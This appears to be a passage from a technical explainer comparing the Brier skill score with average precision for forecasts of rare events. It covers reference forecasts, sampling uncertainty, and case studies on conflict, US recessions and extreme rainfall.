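Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, names persistence as the usual alternative to climatology as a reference forecast. A persistence forecast assumes that tomorrow will be like today. Although it uses current information, it can be much easier to beat than climatology on the BSS, because a forecaster who says 100% after a day with a flare and 0% after any other day makes a squared error of 1 with every mistake. Suppose flares occur on 10% of all days and on 40% of the days that follow a flare. In 1,000 days, persistence would miss about 60 flares and give about 60 false alarms, so its Brier score would be 0.12 and its BSS −0.33 relative to the sample base rate.

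A weighted average of persistence and climatology is a stricter test. In the same example, weighting persistence by one-third and climatology by two-thirds changes the 100% and 0% to 40% and about 7%, the observed frequencies after days with and without a flare. The BSS is then 0.11. When the weights are chosen to match the observed frequencies in this way, the BSS equals the square of the correlation between one day's outcome and the next, so it can't be negative. Camporeale and Berger found that the official US forecasts of M flares had the lowest Brier scores of the methods they compared, but that plain persistence did about as well on several yes-or-no measures. The Brier score's penalty for extreme probabilities may help explain this difference, since the yes-or-no measures do not penalize persistence's extreme probabilities in the same way.

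Others have argued that climatology is too strict a reference. Jolliffe and Stephenson describe a 2004 critique by Mason, who objected that it gives other uninformed forecasts a negative expected BSS. A forecast with some skill can then score close to zero and look worthless. The problem is common in weather forecasting, where the stated probability is often the share of a model's runs in which the event happens. If each forecast is based on ten random draws from the climatology, the expected BSS is −0.10, only because ten draws give a noisy estimate of the base rate. Müller and colleagues proposed in 2005 adding the same sampling noise to the reference, so that random draws would no longer score worse than the reference.

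Mason proposed a reference that depends on the forecasts being scored, chosen so that uninformed forecasts would not have negative expected scores. Jolliffe and Stephenson object that a positive score then no longer guarantees skill. A simple reference of this general kind can also make a forecast look more useful than it is. The relabelled version of A, which gave probabilities of 100%, 50% and 1%, had a BSS of −0.47. If the reference is instead those same probabilities, shuffled at random among the cases, its skill is 0.46. The forecast does beat a random arrangement of its own numbers, but anyone using those numbers to make decisions could still do better, on average over all cost ratios, by always assuming the base rate.

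Jolliffe and Stephenson's proof shows why no choice of score can remove this conflict entirely. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for stating p when the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty when it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a penalty of (1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p). For a proper score, this must be lowest at p = q, so its slope there is zero. Writing S₀′ and S₁′ for the slopes of the two penalties, this requires

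S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −p / (1 − p)

An equitable score gives every constant forecast the same expected penalty. At a base rate of π, (1 − π)S₀(p) + πS₁(p) must therefore stay the same whatever p is, which requires

S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −π / (1 − π)

The ratio has to change with p in the first equation and stay fixed in the second, so no score can satisfy both. The Brier score satisfies the first. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome has a ratio of −1, so it satisfies the second only when the base rate is 50%.

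The proof does not cover a BSS that uses the sample's base rate, because its divisor depends on every outcome in the sample. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the conflict extends to such scores but have not proved it.

The second equation also shows that equitability would help little when base rates vary. Because the equation contains π, a score that treats all constant forecasts alike where the base rate is 10% would not do so where it is 1%. Jolliffe and Stephenson's advice to require forecasts to beat the best uninformed forecast is more practical, but an evaluator still has to decide what counts as uninformed. For a user who already knows the local and seasonal rates and wants to know when the next event will happen, the best uninformed forecast is an up-to-date estimate of those rates from earlier data.

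## What do studies that report both measures find, and how firm are their results?

Forecast B scores 0.014 higher than forecast A on the Brier skill score (BSS) but 0.018 lower on average precision (AP). Either difference could easily reverse with another 10,000 cases of the same kind. Many published comparisons include fewer than 100 events, so some of the disagreements they report between the two measures may be noise.

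### How many events does a comparison need?

A's BSS of 0.364 comes from 100 events. Its standard error would be about 0.04 if the forecasts stayed fixed and only the outcomes varied, and 0.046 if the evaluator also drew new cases. The larger standard error gives a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.45. The 50 cases in A's top group account for 85% of the corresponding variance, so having many easy non-events does little to make the score more certain.

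| Sample | Cases | Events | Standard error of A's BSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the original | 1,000 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Original | 10,000 | 100 | 0.046 |
| Original plus 90,000 non-events forecast at almost 0% | 100,000 | 100 | 0.046 |
| Ten times the original | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.015 |

AP is about as uncertain. A's AP of 0.403 has a standard error of 0.048. Boyd and colleagues, whose comparison of PR-AUC estimators appeared earlier, also tested methods for calculating confidence intervals. They found some of the methods invalid and recommended two simple ones. The statistical program MedCalc cites their paper for an interval on the log-odds scale:

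ln[AP / (1 − AP)] ± 1.96 / √[n × AP × (1 − AP)]

Here n is the number of events, and the formula does not include the number of non-events. Converted back from log-odds, the interval for A runs from 0.31 to 0.50. In an example from MedCalc, a researcher who expects an AP of 0.55 and wants to show that it is above 0.40 needs 43 events. With nine non-events per event, the researcher needs 430 cases in total. At a base rate of 1%, the same number of events would require 4,300 cases.

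Such formulas are approximations. Hughes-Oliver found that a normal distribution can describe the error in a point on the precision-recall curve quite well, but that the sample size needed depends heavily on the base rate and the part of the curve. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (2008) derives an exact variance for the Brier score but has to approximate the variance of the BSS.

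Comparing two forecasts on the same cases can be much more precise than these intervals suggest, because part of the luck affects both forecasts alike. For example, an event that nobody could have foreseen lowers both scores. A and the version with two percentage points added to every probability each have a BSS with a standard error of almost 0.05, but the difference between the two scores, 0.04, has a standard error of only 0.007. The evaluator can therefore be confident that the added bias made the forecast worse.

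Pairing helps less when the forecasts are very different. How much it helps with A and B depends on how their groups overlap, which the example does not specify. If they overlap as much as possible, the difference in BSS has a standard error of 0.047, compared with 0.056 if each forecast had its own sample. The difference in AP also has a standard error of 0.047. Both leads are therefore less than half a standard error, and B's lead in BSS would need about 4,500 events to reach two standard errors.

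### Events that come in clusters

All these calculations assume independent cases. But a recession lasts for months, and fighting in one district often continues into the next month or spreads to a neighboring one. Thirty-six months of recession contain much less information than 36 separate recessions would.

Wilks (2010), in *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score*, studied dependence between cases that follow one another in time. This dependence makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow and makes differences look more significant than they are. The effect grows as forecasts become more accurate and as events become rarer. Good forecasts resemble the outcomes, so good forecasts of a persistent event must be persistent too.

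Wilks also found that dependence affects the BSS less than the Brier score, and that tests based on the BSS are better at detecting skill, especially for less accurate forecasts of rare events. Dividing by climatology's score helps because a sample with unusually many events raises the Brier scores of both A and climatology, and the ratio cancels part of that variation. Dividing by a fixed number instead would increase A's standard error from 0.046 to 0.069.

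Jarman and Smith give examples in which successive states of a system are correlated but the forecast scores are not, and examples of the reverse, so an evaluator should check the scores themselves for correlation. *Asymptotic Variance of Brier (Skill) Score in the Presence of Serial Correlation* (2015) derives standard errors that allow for correlated scores, and uses simulations and a macroeconomic example to show that the correction matters.

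Another solution is a block bootstrap, in which the evaluator builds many artificial samples by drawing runs of consecutive months from the data, instead of single months, and recalculates the score for each one. The spread of the scores then reflects some of the clustering.

### Which measure is better at separating similar models?

A measure can have a narrow confidence interval and still be poor at telling models apart if it changes little when a model improves. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, combined these two properties to compare PR-AUC with the ROC area. His simulations drew the scores of events and non-events from two bell curves and moved the curves apart in small steps. Each step gave one ROC area and one PR-AUC, so Beam could convert any PR-AUC into the corresponding ROC area. He then simulated 10,000 samples at several levels of model quality, found the 95% interval for each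 measure, and converted the PR-AUC interval to the ROC scale.

With 10,000 cases per sample, the translated PR-AUC intervals were typically about 10% wider than the ROC intervals. For poor models (a ROC area of 0.65) at a base rate of 1%, they were about 30% wider. The PR-AUC intervals were narrower only for excellent models (a ROC area of 0.95) at base rates of 20% or less. Samples of 1,000 and 100,000 cases gave similar results.

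Beam also used data on 69,973 diabetes patients, about 9% of whom returned to hospital within 30 days. A simple model had a ROC area of 0.646 (interval 0.639 to 0.654) and a PR-AUC of 0.166 (interval 0.160 to 0.173). Converted to the ROC scale, the PR-AUC interval runs from 0.634 to 0.659, which is over 70% wider than the ROC area's interval, although it is slightly narrower before conversion.

Beam repeatedly split the data and, in each trial, used ROC area and PR-AUC on a small validation set to choose separately among six versions of a machine-learning model. The two measures led to different choices in 218 of 499 trials. In 134 of those 218, the version chosen by ROC area had the higher PR-AUC on the large test set. Choosing by ROC area would have been slightly better even for someone who cared only about PR-AUC, with an average gain of 0.0017.

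This is a good argument against choosing between weak models by PR-AUC in small samples. It applies less clearly to strong forecasts of rare events, like A and B, whose ROC areas are 0.936 and 0.973. Beam assumed that better models move all events up by the same amount, and he did not test the Brier score.

### Armed conflict: opposite rankings

The clearest published reversal is in forecasts of political violence in Africa. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) compares two forecasting systems, VIEWS and HydraNet. VIEWS, the Violence and Impact Early Warning System, combines many models that use conflict history, protests, geography, economics and politics. HydraNet is a neural network that uses only past deaths from violence. Each case is one month in one grid cell about 55 km across, and the event is at least one death from a given type of violence. The forecasts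 cover the 36 months from 2016 to 2018.

| Type of violence | AP, VIEWS | AP, HydraNet | Brier score, VIEWS | Brier score, HydraNet | ROC area, VIEWS | ROC area, HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a state | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.0046 | 0.009 | 0.921 | 0.907 |
| Between non-state groups | 0.047 | 0.134 | 0.0020 | 0.004 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| One-sided, against civilians | 0.138 | 0.162 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.900 | 0.884 |

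For every type of violence, HydraNet has the higher AP and VIEWS has the better Brier score. Von der Maase treats AP as the main measure, as earlier work on VIEWS did, and concludes that HydraNet performs best across all tasks. The Brier scores do not support so broad a conclusion.

The paper puts the base rate at about 0.5% but does not separate the types of violence or give the number of events. At that rate, climatology would have a Brier score of 0.0050. For violence involving a state, the BSS would then be about 0.08 for VIEWS and −0.81 for HydraNet. The VIEWS figure is fragile, since a base rate of 0.45% would make it slightly negative. HydraNet's BSS would be positive only if the base rate were above 0.9%.

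The other two types can't be converted in the same way. At a base rate of 0.5%, the VIEWS score of 0.0020 for violence between non-state groups would give a BSS of 0.60. But if the forecast is calibrated, its AP of 0.047 means its BSS can't be above 0.047, so the base rate must be much lower than 0.5%.

Miscalibration is at least part of the cause of HydraNet's negative BSS, because a calibrated forecast can't score worse than climatology on the same cases. HydraNet's Brier score is 0.009 and climatology's is 0.005, so the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, must be at least 0.004. The root-mean-square gap between the stated probabilities and observed frequencies is therefore at least six percentage points, for an event that happens in one case in 200.

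The training method may explain the gap. Von der Maase chose HydraNet's settings mainly to maximize AP, trained it more often on areas with deaths, and used a loss function that emphasizes rare and difficult cases. All three choices can distort probabilities without harming the ranking, but the paper includes no test of whether they did, or of whether recalibration would put HydraNet ahead of VIEWS.

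Crossing ROC curves may also contribute. For violence involving a state and violence against civilians, VIEWS has the larger ROC area and HydraNet the higher AP, which would normally mean that their ROC curves cross. But the scores are averages over months, and von der Maase took the VIEWS figures from the best models and ensembles in earlier publications, so the AP and Brier score for VIEWS may come from different forecasts. For violence between non-state groups, HydraNet has both the higher AP and the larger ROC area, so there is no sign of a crossing in those figures.

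Sampling error is hard to judge because the paper gives no confidence intervals for the comparison. von der Maase trained HydraNet 12 times and reported the version closest to the average, which guards against a lucky training run but does not show how the scores would change with a different three years of conflict. HydraNet's AP leads of 0.03 and 0.02 could be fragile. Its lead for violence between non-state groups is larger, with an AP almost three times that of VIEWS.

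HydraNet and a no-change (persistence) forecast also ranked differently on the two measures. For violence involving a state, the no-change forecast had a lower AP (0.13) than HydraNet but a better Brier score (0.007 against 0.009). When von der Maase added the Middle East, HydraNet again had the higher AP for this type of violence (0.447 against 0.28) and the worse Brier score (0.012 against 0.010). For violence between non-state groups in the larger region, HydraNet did better on both measures, with an AP of 0.357 against 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.004 against 0.005.

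Rankings can also depend on how far ahead the models forecast. *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) used a different statistical method to forecast state-based conflict in Africa for 2015–17. Its model had an AP of 0.270 over 36 months. It did better than the best VIEWS ensemble in the first three months but slightly worse on average over the whole period.

### US recessions: mostly agreement, from four recessions

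Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, forecast whether the United States would be in recession three, six or twelve months later. They used 122 monthly economic series and tested their forecasts on 1990–2024. The country was in recession for 36 of the 420 months in that period, a base rate of 8.6%.

Their method replaces each series with a signal that is 1 if the series is unusually weak by historical standards and 0 otherwise. They fed these "at-risk" signals into a logistic regression and compared it with three models that used the original series: a logistic regression, a logistic regression on eight combined factors, and XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees. The BSS values below compare their Brier scores with 0.0784, the score from always forecasting 8.6%.

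| Model | PR-AUC, 3 months | PR-AUC, 6 months | PR-AUC, 12 months | BSS, 3 months | BSS, 6 months | BSS, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk signals, logistic | 0.718 | 0.370 | 0.398 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Original series, logistic | 0.501 | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.12 | −0.23 | −0.54 |
| Combined factors, logistic | 0.552 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.38 |
| Original series, XGBoost | 0.584 | 0.338 | 0.351 | 0.21 | −0.08 | −0.25 |

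The two measures rank all four models in the same order at three months and at twelve. At six months, the order differs only for the top two. The combined factors have the higher PR-AUC, while the at-risk signals have the slightly better Brier score, 0.082 against 0.083.

That disagreement could easily be sampling noise. Billakanti and Shin resampled the data with a block bootstrap, using blocks that averaged at least seven months. At six months, the combined factors beat the at-risk signals in 68% of the bootstrap samples on PR-AUC and in 49% on the Brier score. The three-month results are firmer. XGBoost beat the at-risk signals in only 2.4% of samples on PR-AUC and 11.4% on the Brier score. For the logistic regression on the original series, the figures were 2.9% and 0.3%, so neither measure consistently separated the models more clearly.

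The best PR-AUC is 0.718, with a bootstrap interval from 0.41 to 0.90. If the 36 recession months were independent, the log-odds formula would give 0.55 to 0.84. The bootstrap interval is 1.7 times as wide, roughly what one would expect from 12 independent events. Even the bootstrap interval may be too narrow, because the months come from only four recessions, and by the official dates half of them belong to the recession of 2007–09.

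The negative BSS values are easy to miss in the original paper because it compares Brier scores with 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. Every model in the table does better than that, but none of the four has any skill at six or twelve months when compared with always forecasting the sample base rate, even though their PR-AUCs are two to nearly five times the 0.086 expected from an uninformative forecast.

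The reference is somewhat strict, since nobody knew in 1990 that recessions would become less common. By the official dates, the country was in recession for about 16% of the initial training period, 1960–89. A constant forecast of 16% would have had a Brier score of 0.084. Two of the four models beat that score at six months, but none did at twelve.

The measures disagree more often in the paper's other tests. Billakanti and Shin compared the logistic regression on at-risk signals with XGBoost on the original values for five sets of series, ranging from a single interest-rate gap to all 122 series. This gave 15 comparisons over the three horizons. The measures agree on the better model in eight of them. In the other seven, the at-risk model has the higher PR-AUC but the worse Brier score.

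With ten well-known indicators and a twelve-month horizon, for example, the at-risk model has a higher PR-AUC than XGBoost (0.451 versus 0.343) but a lower BSS (−0.49 versus −0.15). The at-risk model's BSS is negative in all seven disagreements, so its probabilities did not match the observed frequencies in this sample. The paper does not show whether recalibration would remove the disagreements. The disagreements are also far from independent evidence, because all 15 comparisons use the same four recessions.

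The largest mismatch comes from a model that uses only the share of series at risk. At three months, its PR-AUC is 0.541, higher than the 0.501 of the logistic regression on the original series. But its Brier score is 0.151, which gives a BSS of −0.93, compared with 0.12 for the logistic regression. The root-mean-square gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies must be at least 27 percentage points. Some of that gap could be due to chance, because the sample has only four recessions. Siegert derived approximate sampling variances for the reliability and resolution terms, but an evaluator would have to adapt them because the months are not independent.

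Results that depend on so few recessions are also sensitive to small modelling choices. When Billakanti and Shin set the at-risk thresholds separately for each sector of the economy, the twelve-month PR-AUC rose from 0.398 to 0.508, and the BSS rose from −0.11 to −0.08. When they instead set the thresholds separately for each series, PR-AUC fell to 0.313 and the BSS to −0.25. Both measures rank the three versions in the same order, but PR-AUC varies nearly as much across these versions as it does across the four main models.

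### Extreme rain and thunderstorms

Grazzini, Dorrington and colleagues (2024), in *Improving forecasts of precipitation extremes over Northern and Central Italy*, tested MaLCoX, a machine-learning system that forecasts days of extreme rain up to ten days ahead. They counted a day as an event if rainfall in at least one of 94 warning areas exceeded the 99th percentile for that area's wet days and the affected area was larger than 1,000 square km. The test covered 898 days, and about 58 of them had an event, a base rate of 6.5%.

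MaLCoX had a higher AP at every lead time than the rainfall forecasts of the European weather model it was built on. Its forecasts seven days ahead scored about as well as the weather model's forecasts four days ahead. However, MaLCoX gave probabilities, while the weather model's forecasts were yes or no. At this base rate, a yes-or-no forecast with 50% precision and 50% recall can't have an AP above 0.28, because it ranks all the cases it doesn't flag equally. A forecast with the same precision and recall at one threshold that also ranked the cases above and below that threshold would normally score higher. Grazzini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, and plan to compare MaLCoX with probabilities from multiple runs of the weather model.

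One study used both average precision (AP) and the Brier score to test whether adding large-scale weather patterns over the Atlantic and Europe improves forecasts based on local conditions. On both measures, adding these patterns made little difference for the first several days. At longer lead times, AP rose slightly on the training data. On the test data, the largest gain in AP came at six days, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The Brier score results were similar. Up to six days ahead, the full system scored about the same as a version with only local conditions, and after that it matched a version with only large-scale patterns.

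The measures therefore agree on this question, but the evidence is weak. With 58 independent events, an AP of 0.50 would have an interval from 0.37 to 0.63. Grazzini and colleagues plot their scores against lead time instead of listing them, so their BSS cannot be calculated exactly. A forecast needs a Brier score below 0.060 to beat the sample base rate. Beating a seasonal reference is only slightly harder, because extreme rain occurs on about 12% of autumn days and 5% of other days, and forecasting just those rates would give a BSS of about 0.015.

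If a severe-storm study shows its precision-recall curves only as a performance diagram, readers can see whether two forecasts' curves cross but need the underlying values to calculate AP. Other studies use the areas under the curves directly. *Improving Medium Range Severe Weather Prediction through Transformer Post-processing* (2025), for example, evaluates its forecasts with the BSS and the areas under both the precision-recall and ROC curves.

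*Increasing NWP Thunderstorm Predictability Using Ensemble Data and Machine Learning* (2025) examines how much thunderstorm forecasts improve when forecasters average the probabilities from several runs of a weather model. The main trend in the BSS also appears in PR-AUC and in three measures for yes-or-no forecasts.

The improvement in the BSS from averaging is mathematically guaranteed, because for any outcome the squared error of the average probability is never larger than the average of the runs' squared errors. The difference equals the variance among the runs' probabilities, so averaging helps most when the runs disagree most.

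Averaging forecasts carries no such guarantee for PR-AUC. Suppose one run gives an event a 50% probability and a non-event 40%, while another gives the event 10% and the non-event 90%. Their APs are 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75. The averaged probabilities are 30% for the event and 65% for the non-event, so AP falls to 0.5, although the Brier score improves from an average of 0.51 to 0.46. The agreement between the two measures in the thunderstorm study may therefore not hold for other averaged forecasts, which could gain on the BSS while losing on PR-AUC.
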